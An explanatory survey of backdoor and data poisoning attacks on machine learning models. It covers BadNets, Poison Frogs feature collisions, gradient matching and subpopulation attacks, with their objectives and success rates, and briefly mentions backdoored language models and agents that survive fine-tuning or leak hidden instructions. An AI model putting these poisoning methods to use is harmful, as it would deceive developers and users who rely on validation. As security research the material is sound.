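# Backdoor poisoning attacks on machine learning models

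## What a backdoor is and how it gets into a model

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Suppose a car's software classifies photographs of road signs. With a backdoor, it might label stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker on them, in which case it outputs "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that behaved much like this, using a yellow Post-it note as the trigger.

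Ordinary software had backdoors long before machine learning models did. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional kind as malicious code that gives extra privileges to anyone who knows a secret password, while the program runs normally for everyone else. An auditor can in principle find that code by reading the program. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that no programmer wrote, so a backdoor triggered by a sticker, for example, does not appear as a readable instruction.

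An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, altering its architecture, or poisoning its training data. Data poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is the most common method in the research literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which the report calls trojans.

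### How a classifier learns and how developers test it

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developer supplies photographs with the right label attached to each. For every photograph the classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and a loss function measures how far that output lies from the attached label. Training nudges the parameters, over many rounds, in whatever direction brings the total loss down. For S training examples, each an input x with a label z, the procedure looks for

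$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i)$$

where F is the network, Θ its parameters and 𝓛 the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to what a stop sign is. Suppose a few hundred training photographs show a yellow sticker and carry the label "speed limit". A rule that connects the sticker with "speed limit" then lowers the loss, just as a rule connecting red octagons with "stop" does, and training can pick up both. The network needs enough capacity to learn the two tasks side by side, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out.

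A large network can memorise its training examples, so low loss on them is weak evidence that it will work on new inputs. Developers therefore measure its accuracy on a validation set, which is made up of labelled examples held back from training. This check relies on what *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls stationarity, the assumption that the training data and the model's later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker who controls some of the training data or some of the later inputs can break this assumption. A validation set of normal road photographs contains no yellow stickers, so high accuracy on it doesn't show how the model will classify signs that have them.

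If the victim shuffles a poisoned dataset before splitting it, some poisoned examples end up in the validation set with the attacker's labels, and the backdoor raises the model's score on those examples.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

The usual classification of these attacks comes from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers from about fifteen years. The US standards institute followed it in its own terminology (NIST, 2025). The survey deals mainly with image classifiers, and the roughly 45 attacks in its catalogue all come from computer vision, although Cinà and colleagues argue that the scheme also applies to other data. For a model that writes text, "target class" has to become "target behaviour", such as leaking a password or producing insecure code.

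Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. The crudest version swaps labels, so that photographs of dogs are labeled "parrot" and photographs of parrots "dog". In one of the earliest published examples, Nelson and colleagues (2008) wrote spam emails full of words from legitimate mail; the spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block ordinary messages. Deep networks are harder to degrade this way. Cinà and colleagues (2022) judged that known attacks on them required control of an unrealistically large share of the training set, and left open whether such attacks could do serious damage in practice. Lu, Kamath and Yu came closer to a practical attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), with a method that generates tens of thousands of poisoned examples in one pass.

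Targeted poisoning makes a model make errors on specific inputs that the attacker chooses and does not alter at test time. For example, the model might label one photograph of a dog as "parrot" while still labeling other dog photographs correctly. The attacker has to know that photograph, or something very close to it, before training starts.

Backdoor poisoning affects any input that carries the trigger, including photographs taken after the model was trained. Cinà and colleagues therefore call it a more ambitious goal than causing errors on specific inputs chosen in advance. But the attacker needs to control both the training data and, to insert the trigger, the test input. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires both. An attacker can also limit the backdoor to a single class. Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which make the model assign inputs from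 every class to the target class, from class-conditional triggers, which work on only one class. For example, a class-conditional sticker makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but doesn't change how it classifies warning signs.

Security engineers also sort attacks by the property they violate, such as availability or integrity. An attack violates availability when it makes a system unusable or unreliable for its ordinary users. It violates integrity when the system works normally for those users but gives wrong outputs where the attacker wants them. Indiscriminate poisoning violates availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity.

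Barreno and colleagues, writing about spam filters and intrusion detectors, defined integrity and availability attacks by the type of error they cause. An integrity attack lets hostile input through, while an availability attack blocks benign input. They treated the number of affected inputs as a separate question. Under their scheme, an attacker who trains a filter to block one company's mail has carried out a targeted availability attack, which has no obvious place in the threefold division.

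A validation test exposes indiscriminate poisoning almost by definition, because the attack lowers the accuracy that the test measures. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a jointly trained model, in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the training data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. They expected any validation set to reveal it. Targeted poisoning goes undetected because it causes so few errors. Misclassifying one photograph in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the targeted photograph may not be in the set. A backdoor may cause thousands of errors and still go undetected, because all of them occur on inputs that are not in the test set.

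### Three scenarios for training a model

What a victim can do about any of this depends on who trains the model and on what. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three scenarios.

When training from scratch, the victim starts with random weights and uses data gathered from outside, such as web pages or malware samples labeled by a vendor. The attacker controls only some of the examples and sometimes their labels. The victim chooses the architecture and training procedure, and can in theory inspect the finished model and every item in the dataset. In practice, large datasets make a full inspection infeasible. Reese and colleagues consider it all but certain that developers of modern systems cannot validate every training sample. Inspection can also fail on small datasets if the attacker uses a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept.

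Fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already trained. An image network of this kind has a feature extractor, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a final layer, which classifies that representation. The victim adapts the network to a new task with a smaller dataset, retraining either the final layer alone or the whole network. The attacker controls part of the new data. The victim again runs the training and can examine both the data and the result, with far fewer examples to check. But if the starting model is public, the attacker can download it and work out beforehand what representation a poisoned example will produce. For language models, "fine-tuning" covers several stages, including training on example instructions and on human preference ratings, and each uses data that somebody could poison.

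The third scenario is outsourcing, which the survey calls model training. A victim without enough computing power sends a dataset and a specification of the network to another company, which returns the trained parameters. The attacker is the trainer and controls the whole procedure. Gu and colleagues allow the trainer to add examples with any labels, change the learning rate, or set parameters by hand. The victim never sees what data the trainer used, but keeps a private validation set and can refuse the model if its accuracy on that set falls below a threshold. The threshold might come from a service contract or from a simpler model trained in-house. A victim who receives the weights can also analyse them and confirm that the architecture is the one ordered, while a victim with only online access can send queries and look at the answers.

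Indiscriminate poisoning makes little sense for a dishonest trainer, because it ruins the model's accuracy, the only figure that decides whether the model is accepted. The exceptions are attacks that preserve accuracy and damage something else, such as Cinà's "sponge" poisoning, which slows a model's predictions. Targeted poisoning would pass the acceptance test, but Cinà and colleagues found that researchers had studied it only in the other two scenarios, perhaps because a trainer with full control can plant a backdoor with the same effort.

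Researchers have studied backdoors in all three settings. Gu and colleagues began with outsourced training in 2017. The same year, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a few poisoned photographs to a training set, without altering the training process.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned base models

The term "fine-tuning attack" is used for two different attacks. In one, the base model is clean and the attacker poisons the data the victim fine-tunes it on. In the other, the base model already contains a backdoor and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. The survey's definition mixes the two, because its victim downloads a pretrained model from an untrusted source while its attacker tampers with the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) distinguishes more clearly between attackers who supply a poisoned dataset and attackers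 who supply a model with poisoned weights for others to fine-tune.

A victim who fine-tunes a poisoned base model can't find the backdoor by checking the fine-tuning examples, because those examples are clean. This case is more like outsourcing, and the survey puts one such attack in that category. The attack's backdoor is designed to survive when the victim retrains the last layers on clean data.

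A backdoor planted in a pretrained model, unlike one introduced through poisoned data, has to survive the victim's own training, and it often does. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita et al., 2020) reported success rates of up to 100% after fine-tuning, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's dataset or training settings. The 2021 work on layerwise poisoning observed that fine-tuning erases backdoors in a network's higher layers, so it placed them in the first layers. In experiments on AI agents, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found success rates still above 90% after training on thousands of clean examples.

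A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that revealed its operator's hidden instructions whenever the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack worked only about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. A 40% success rate is too low for some purposes but enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the 0.13-point gap in accuracy is too small to raise suspicion. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as the core threat, where a user inherits a backdoored model that looks fine on normal evaluations.

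### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Papers on backdoors report both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a triggered input, and give 90% as an example of a high value.

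A hypothetical example shows why one figure is not enough. A tester has 1,000 ordinary photographs of signs, 300 of them showing speed limits, and 200 photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker. The tester tries three models, the last of which is broken and outputs "speed limit" for every photograph.

| Model | Correct on 1,000 ordinary signs | "Speed limit" on 200 stickered stop signs |
|---|---|---|
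| Honest | 950 (95.0%) | 4 (2%) |
| Backdoored | 948 (94.8%) | 190 (95%) |
| Broken | 300 (30.0%) | 200 (100%) |

A successful backdoor needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy alone does not distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. Judged by attack success rate alone, the broken model would be the best attack, even though no victim would install it.

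The second column is distorted if the triggered photographs already belong to the target class, because correct answers then count as successes for the attacker. It should also be compared with an unpoisoned model's result, because a sticker big enough to hide the word "stop" would cause mistakes in any network. Clean accuracy is measured more loosely for language models. Reese and colleagues used the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in its place.

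The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, but papers calculate it in different ways. Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the clean training set. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones therefore gives a rate of 10%, although the poisoned examples make up only 9.1% of the data the model is trained on.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

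The word "targeted" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Barreno and colleagues used it in 2010 for an attack aimed at a particular input. Gu and colleagues use it for an attack that aims for a particular output, such as making a model classify stop signs with stickers on them as speed limit signs. An untargeted attack, in their sense, succeeds with any wrong label. The "targeted backdoor attacks" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper also aim for a chosen label, and many different faces can trigger them.

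Cinà and colleagues distinguish which inputs an attack affects from whether it aims at a specific wrong class or at any error. "Targeted poisoning" means an attack on chosen inputs, while a "target class" is the output the attacker chose. A backdoor attack normally has a target class but is not targeted poisoning.

### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

Stickers on stop signs also appear in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an honestly trained model get them wrong. The attacker does not interfere with the training. Evtimov and colleagues, for example, computed sticker patterns to exploit weaknesses that the network already had. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. A backdoor attacker instead creates the weakness during training and so can choose almost any sticker, including one that looks like ordinary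 litter.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because a backdoor relies on a neural network working as intended. Neural networks are designed to detect properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

Backdoor triggers and adversarial patterns can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. Some adversarial patterns are universal, meaning that a single pattern causes errors on many different images, much as a trigger does. The TrojAI programme faced this problem when it asked research teams to identify which of many finished models contained a backdoor. A patch that reliably changed a model's output might be the planted trigger or an adversarial pattern that the detector had found by chance, and false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. The organisers tried to make the two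 easier to distinguish by making their test models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up from unpoisoned data. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a trigger.

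## Targeted poisoning of a single image: the Poison Frogs attack

A backdoor attacker normally has to alter the input at test time, which isn't always possible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but cannot edit it. An attacker also can't easily put a trigger on somebody walking past a staffed security desk. The Poison Frogs attack changes only the training data and makes a model misclassify one chosen, unaltered image.

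It is also a clean-label attack, so the attacker has no control over the labels. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because the attacker could add a copy of the chosen image with the wrong label and let the network memorise it. The attacker doesn't know the victim's other training data but does know the network and its weights. Shafahi and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because many developers start from the same few public networks.

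### How a feature collision works

Suppose the attacker wants a model to label one particular photograph of a fish as "dog". This photograph is the target. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image, and changes its pixels slightly until the network's feature extractor gives it almost the same internal representation as the fish. A human checker still sees a dog and labels it "dog". Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. They find the poisoned image **p** by solving

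$$\mathbf{p} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \; \|\phi(\mathbf{x}) - \phi(\mathbf{t})\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}\|_2^2$$

where **x** is a candidate image, **t** the target, **b** the base image and φ the feature extractor.

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's representation and the target's. When it is small, the final layer receives nearly the same input for both images. The second term is the squared difference in pixels between the candidate and the base image, and it keeps the candidate looking like a dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, a person checking the image may notice the tampering, and if it is too high, the representations stay too far apart. Both terms can be small at once because a deep network is highly nonlinear, so a slight change in pixels can move the representation a long way.

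The victim then trains the final layer on a dataset that includes the poisoned image. This layer separates dogs from fish with a flat boundary in representation space. To classify the poisoned image as a dog, training has to tilt the boundary until that image lies on the dog side. The target fish has nearly the same representation, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Misclassifying the target adds nothing to the training loss because the target is not in the training set.

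### One poisoned image in a fine-tuning dataset

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3, an image network already trained on the more than one million labelled photographs in ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test photograph as the target and a single poisoned image in the training set.

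All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. The model's overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% in the worst case. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The perfect score was partly due to the setup. The final layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in fine-tuning. Still, one poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data.

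### When the feature extractor changes

The collision exists only in the feature extractor that the attacker used to compute it. If the victim retrains the earlier layers as well, the two representations can separate again.

Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. The target was an airplane and the poisoned image was a frog, and their representations initially overlapped. They added the frog to the data and trained all the layers for ten more passes. This moved the frog's representation back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes. The final decision boundary barely moved.

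The collision had relied on a flaw in the early layers, which gave a picture of a frog an airplane's representation. Because the picture was labeled "frog", it was in effect a useful training example for the victim. Correcting the flaw lowered the loss, so training corrected it.

To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, so that the network could not easily separate the two. They also used 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image, which were about 0.1% of the training set. The attack then made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were airplanes and the poisoned images were frogs, it succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the network had classified with least confidence. The attack failed if they left out the blending,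 the collision step or the variety of base images.

The network started from trained weights, so what Shafahi and colleagues call "end-to-end training" was fine-tuning of all the layers, not training from scratch. The attack also proved fragile in later tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated it with 50 poisoned images, and it succeeded 92% of the time. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which is standard practice, the rate dropped to 51%. Some of the poisoned images would also have failed a human check, including one labelled "cat" that was unrecognisable.

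A similar problem arises when the victim uses a different network from the one the attacker studied. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to make poisoned images that work on unknown networks. They placed the images' representations around the target's representation instead of on top of it, and computed them on several networks at once. They reasoned that a classifier that labels all the surrounding points "frog" will probably also label everything between them "frog".

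### Gradient matching for models trained from scratch

Training from scratch is harder to attack because the feature extractor starts out random and keeps changing. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained this way. The method simulates steps of the victim's training on many networks and adjusts the poisoned images based on the results. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on a single graphics processor, and introduced a method that took less than four hours.

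The ideal poison would be a copy of the target with the wrong label. At each training step it would push the network's parameters in a particular direction, given by the gradient of its loss. The attacker can't add that copy, but can adjust correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. Geiping and colleagues do this by minimising

$$1 - \cos\left( \nabla_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x^{t}), y^{\text{adv}}), \; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x_i + \Delta_i), y_i) \right)$$

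where *x*ᵗ is the target, *y*ᵃᵈᵛ the wrong label and Δᵢ the small change to the *i*-th of P poisoned images. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. Each step that the victim takes to fit the poisoned images then also moves the target towards the wrong label. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the feature extractor doesn't have to stay fixed. The attacker computes the match on one finished network, and nothing guarantees that it will hold while another network trains. In a test on CIFAR-10, though, the two directions stayed positively aligned throughout training.

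Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained an 18-layer network from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, *MetaPoison*'s method in 42.5%, and the feature-collision objective from Poison Frogs in 1.25%, or one run in 80. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 80%. Cinà and colleagues cite this work as showing that feature collision is "totally ineffective" once the feature extractor changes. That is too strong, because feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of runs on a six-layer network in the same comparison.

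Defences did poorly against gradient matching. Filters that looked for unusual training examples did little better than guessing, because the representations of poisoned images were distributed much like those of clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the attack's success, but getting the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even on CIFAR-10.

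### A fixed list of images or any image with the trigger

In targeted poisoning the attacker draws up a list of T inputs before training and picks a wrong label for each. The attack succeeds if the trained model F satisfies

$$F(x_j) = y_j^{\text{adv}} \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, T.$$

Poison Frogs is the case T = 1. A backdoor attacker instead picks a trigger τ and a target class *y*\*. Writing *x* ⊕ τ for the input *x* with the trigger added, the goal is

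$$F(x \oplus \tau) = y^{*} \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The second condition applies to every input rather than to a list of them. No real backdoor meets it completely, and the attack success rate measures how close a backdoor comes.

Backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning both aim to keep the model's behavior normal on inputs they don't target. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that a backdoored model can be right about every natural input, because the intended errors all occur on altered ones. Targeted poisoning, by contrast, has to make the model wrong about at least one natural input.

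Cinà and colleagues write the two attacks as optimisation problems that differ in a single symbol. With the notation slightly simplified, they are

$$\text{Targeted:} \quad \min_{\delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \Theta^{*}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \Theta^{*})$$

$$\text{Backdoor:} \quad \min_{\delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \Theta^{*}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t^{\tau}, \Theta^{*})$$

and in both cases the parameters come from the victim's own training:

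$$\Theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\Theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \Theta).$$

The attacker chooses δ, the changes to the poisoned examples 𝒟ₚ. The victim trains on them and the clean data 𝒟 to obtain the parameters Θ\*. The first term in each objective is the model's loss on clean validation data 𝒱, which the attacker wants to keep low so the model looks normal. The second is the loss on the inputs the attacker cares about, measured against the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor, those inputs carry the trigger τ. Setting the trigger to zero turns the backdoor objective into the targeted one.

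Both formulas contain a finite set of inputs, so they don't show the difference in scope, which depends on whether that set represents a larger one. In a backdoor attack, the triggered images are a sample, and the attacker expects the attack to work on other images with the trigger. Shafahi and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues, optimised their attacks for the same images they later tested. Cinà and colleagues note that such attacks aren't guaranteed to work on even minor variations of the target, such as a change in lighting. This weakens the security desk example, because a camera there takes a new picture of the person on every visit.

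Targeted poisoning works much less well when it targets many images at once. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching with 500 poisoned images to target 30 CIFAR-10 images from the same class. The attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the targets, whereas Geiping and colleagues had reached about 90% on single targets with a similar setup. When the 30 targets also resembled one another, the success rate rose to 13.4%.

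In their survey, Cinà and colleagues classify backdoors, like targeted poisoning, as "sample-specific", meaning that the attack is aimed at a specific set of inputs. A sample-generic attack can affect any input. They don't explain the label for backdoors, but it makes sense if the specific set consists of all inputs with the trigger, such as a sticker. An ordinary user's photograph isn't in that set, whereas indiscriminate poisoning might cause any photograph to be misclassified. The set has no limit on its size, so the label doesn't indicate how many inputs an attack can reach.

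### Attacks on a subpopulation

Jagielski and colleagues also designed an attack that affects unseen inputs without a trigger. The attacker chooses a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs, and tries to make the model wrong only about its members. A filter function defines the group by returning 1 for members and 0 for other inputs. "Target damage" is the increase in the model's error rate on members, and "collateral damage" is the increase on other inputs. The attack is targeted poisoning if the filter selects one image, and indiscriminate poisoning if it selects every input. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on these attacks, describes them as targeting a distribution of inputs instead of isolated points.

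The attacker can define the group by known attributes, such as age and race, or let an algorithm find clusters of images with similar representations. The simplest version of the attack adds mislabeled examples from the group to the training data. Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage on test examples the attacker had never seen. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images raised the error rate on the worst-affected cluster by about 74 percentage points. In a face dataset, 29 poisoned images raised it by 50 points for one group. For the same kinds of network, damage outside the targeted group averaged 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on the faces.

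An attacker can target a group of people. In a dataset for predicting income, an attack on Black women with a high school education lowered the model's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%. But some groups were much harder to attack than others. Even when the attacker added twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members, accuracy didn't fall to zero for any group.

These attacks are broader in scope than targeted poisoning but narrower than backdoors. They work on new inputs, as a backdoor does, but the attacker can't make the model misclassify any input they choose by adding a trigger to it.

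| | Targeted poisoning | Subpopulation poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs affected | Those on a fixed list | Members of a natural group, including new ones | Any input with the trigger, including new ones |
| What the attacker must know before training | The exact inputs | What defines the group, and examples of it | The trigger and the target class |
| Altered at test time? | No | No | Usually |
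| Reuse | Only when a listed input recurs | Whenever a member of the group appears | Whenever the trigger appears |

### Are backdoors more ambitious?

Cinà and colleagues are right to call backdoors more ambitious if they mean that backdoors can affect more inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute this to the attacker's access to inputs at test time, which Shafahi's retailer lacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues also treat this access as the main difference between the two kinds of attack. They consider the difference between one image and many "not essential", since an attack without a trigger could target a collection of images. The 7.2% result for 30 images suggests that the number of targets matters more in practice than they allow.

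A backdoor could still serve the retailer if the competitor's emails already contained a usable trigger, such as the company's name, so that the victim supplied it unknowingly. But such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from a subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, count an attack on every translation that contains a certain word as a subpopulation attack, though the word could also be called a trigger.

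A backdoor trigger is a single pattern that changes the model's output on many different inputs, and several defences try to reconstruct that pattern from the finished model. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger, so these defences have nothing to reconstruct.

Planting a backdoor that works on any image carrying the trigger is not always harder than targeting a single image. An attacker who controls the labels can do it by adding mislabelled images that all carry the same sticker, and Goldblum and colleagues note that networks learn such a pattern easily. When the poisoned images had to keep their correct labels (clean labels) and the network was trained from scratch, single-image attacks did better at first. In a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues that allowed small changes to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, neither of two backdoor attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of three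 networks. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to target single images on the same benchmark and succeeded about 30% of the time on average. Souri and colleagues later adapted gradient matching to plant clean-label backdoors in models trained from scratch.

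## A model trained by an untrusted company: BadNets

A company hired to train a model controls the whole training procedure, including the labels, which the Poison Frogs attacker could not control. Gu and colleagues tested what such a company could do by building backdoored networks, which they called BadNets, first for handwritten digits and then for American road signs. They also tested whether a backdoor would survive when a customer retrained the network on Swedish signs.

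### The trainer's two conditions

The trainer's first condition is to pass the customer's acceptance test. Let Θᵃᵈᵛ be the parameters that the trainer returns for the network F, 𝒜 the accuracy on the customer's validation set, and *a*\* the lowest accuracy the customer accepts. The condition is

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^{*}.$$

The trainer never sees the validation set, so the network has to do well on ordinary inputs in general. The second condition concerns triggered inputs. Let 𝒫(*x*) equal 1 if the input *x* carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer wants

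$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^{*}}(x) \quad \text{whenever } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1,$$

where "arg max" picks out the most probable label, Θ\* stands for the parameters that honest training would have produced, and *l*(*x*) is the label the attacker wants. Since *l* depends on *x*, the attacker isn't limited to one target class. The trigger could also swap two labels, for example.

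The trainer has to meet both conditions through the choice of weights alone, because the customer specified the architecture and would notice any added parts. This rules out the obvious design, in which one network classifies the image, a second looks only for the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's label whenever the second network finds it.

Gu and colleagues produced those weights through training, though a trainer could also edit them directly. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the attacker's labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In some runs, the training error converged only after they changed settings such as the step size, which a hired trainer is free to do.

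### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained without a backdoor, classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every unaltered image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

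In the single-target attack, the network had to read triggered images of one digit as another particular digit, such as 1s as 5s. BadNets tested all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases it was 0.05 points below. On triggered images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time for every pair. The rate was lowest for 1s meant to be read as 5s.

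The all-to-all attack makes the network classify each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The network must still recognize the digit when the trigger is present, because the target label depends on it. On clean images, the average error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honestly trained network. On triggered images, the network failed to give the target label 0.56% of the time. This is close to the ordinary error rate, as expected, since a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 will probably also get the 4's successor wrong.

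Increasing the share of poisoned images raised the error on clean digits and lowered it on digits with the trigger. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data. That share is much larger than the 1% or less that Geiping and colleagues used, but a hired trainer has little reason to keep it small, since the customer never sees the poisoned set.

### How the trigger works as a switch

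A classifier with a single layer is enough to show why a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy untouched. Suppose it gives each photograph a score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and outputs "speed limit" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. Suppose also that every ordinary photograph scores between −5 and 5. Now add one more feature, *t*, which is 1 if a yellow sticker is present and 0 if it isn't, and which is 0 in all the clean data. If training gives this feature a weight of 12, the score becomes

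$$s'(x, t) = w \cdot x + b + 12t.$$

For an ordinary photograph, the new term is 12 × 0, so the score and the label stay the same. Even a validation set of a million ordinary photographs would show no difference. The sticker raises every score by 12, to between 7 and 17. Even the clearest stop sign moves from −5 to 7, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

Any weight above 5 would flip the classification of every photograph with a clear sticker. The larger weight of 12 lets the backdoor work with imperfect triggers too, since a faded sticker that registers as 0.5 still adds 6.

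Training tends to produce such a weight because each example changes the weight on *t* in proportion to its own value of *t*. Clean photographs have *t* = 0, so they never change it, however many there are, while the poisoned photographs all increase it. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), a poisoned stop sign that scores −4 but is labeled "speed limit" has a loss of about 4.02. Once the weight on *t* reaches 12, the same photograph scores 8 and its loss is about 0.0003.

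The example simplifies training by holding the other weights fixed. A poisoned photograph still shows a red octagon but is labeled "speed limit", so until the weight on *t* has grown, training on it also pushes the other weights in the wrong direction. This can reduce accuracy on clean images.

A single layer also can't produce every kind of backdoor. Adding 12 to every score puts all the photographs in one class, but swapping the two classes would require raising some scores and lowering others, which no constant can do. The all-to-all attack on digits has the same problem with ten classes, so it needs hidden layers, which let the trigger's effect depend on the rest of the image.

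### Excess capacity

In the linear example, the classifier has a feature that the clean data never use. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general theory in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider two-class problems and assume that the family of classifiers available to the learner includes one, *h*\*, that labels every ordinary input correctly. The question is whether the family can also memorise arbitrary labels for inputs that never occur in ordinary data. It can memorise a set of such inputs *X*₁ if, for each of the two possible labels *b*, it contains a classifier *ĥ* with

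$$\hat{h}(x) = b \;\; \text{for all } x \in X_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^{*}(x)\big] = 1,$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets that the family can memorise at once, with every combination of labels.

Manoj and Blum proved that, in their framework, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the classifier family can memorise at least one set of inputs that a permitted trigger would produce. The number of poisoned examples their attack needs depends on the complexity of the family and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny.

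If a linear classifier's inputs have *d* coordinates but the ordinary data occupy only an *s*-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. The sticker example has one spare direction, *t*. When there are enough spare directions, a randomly chosen direction will work as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are spare.

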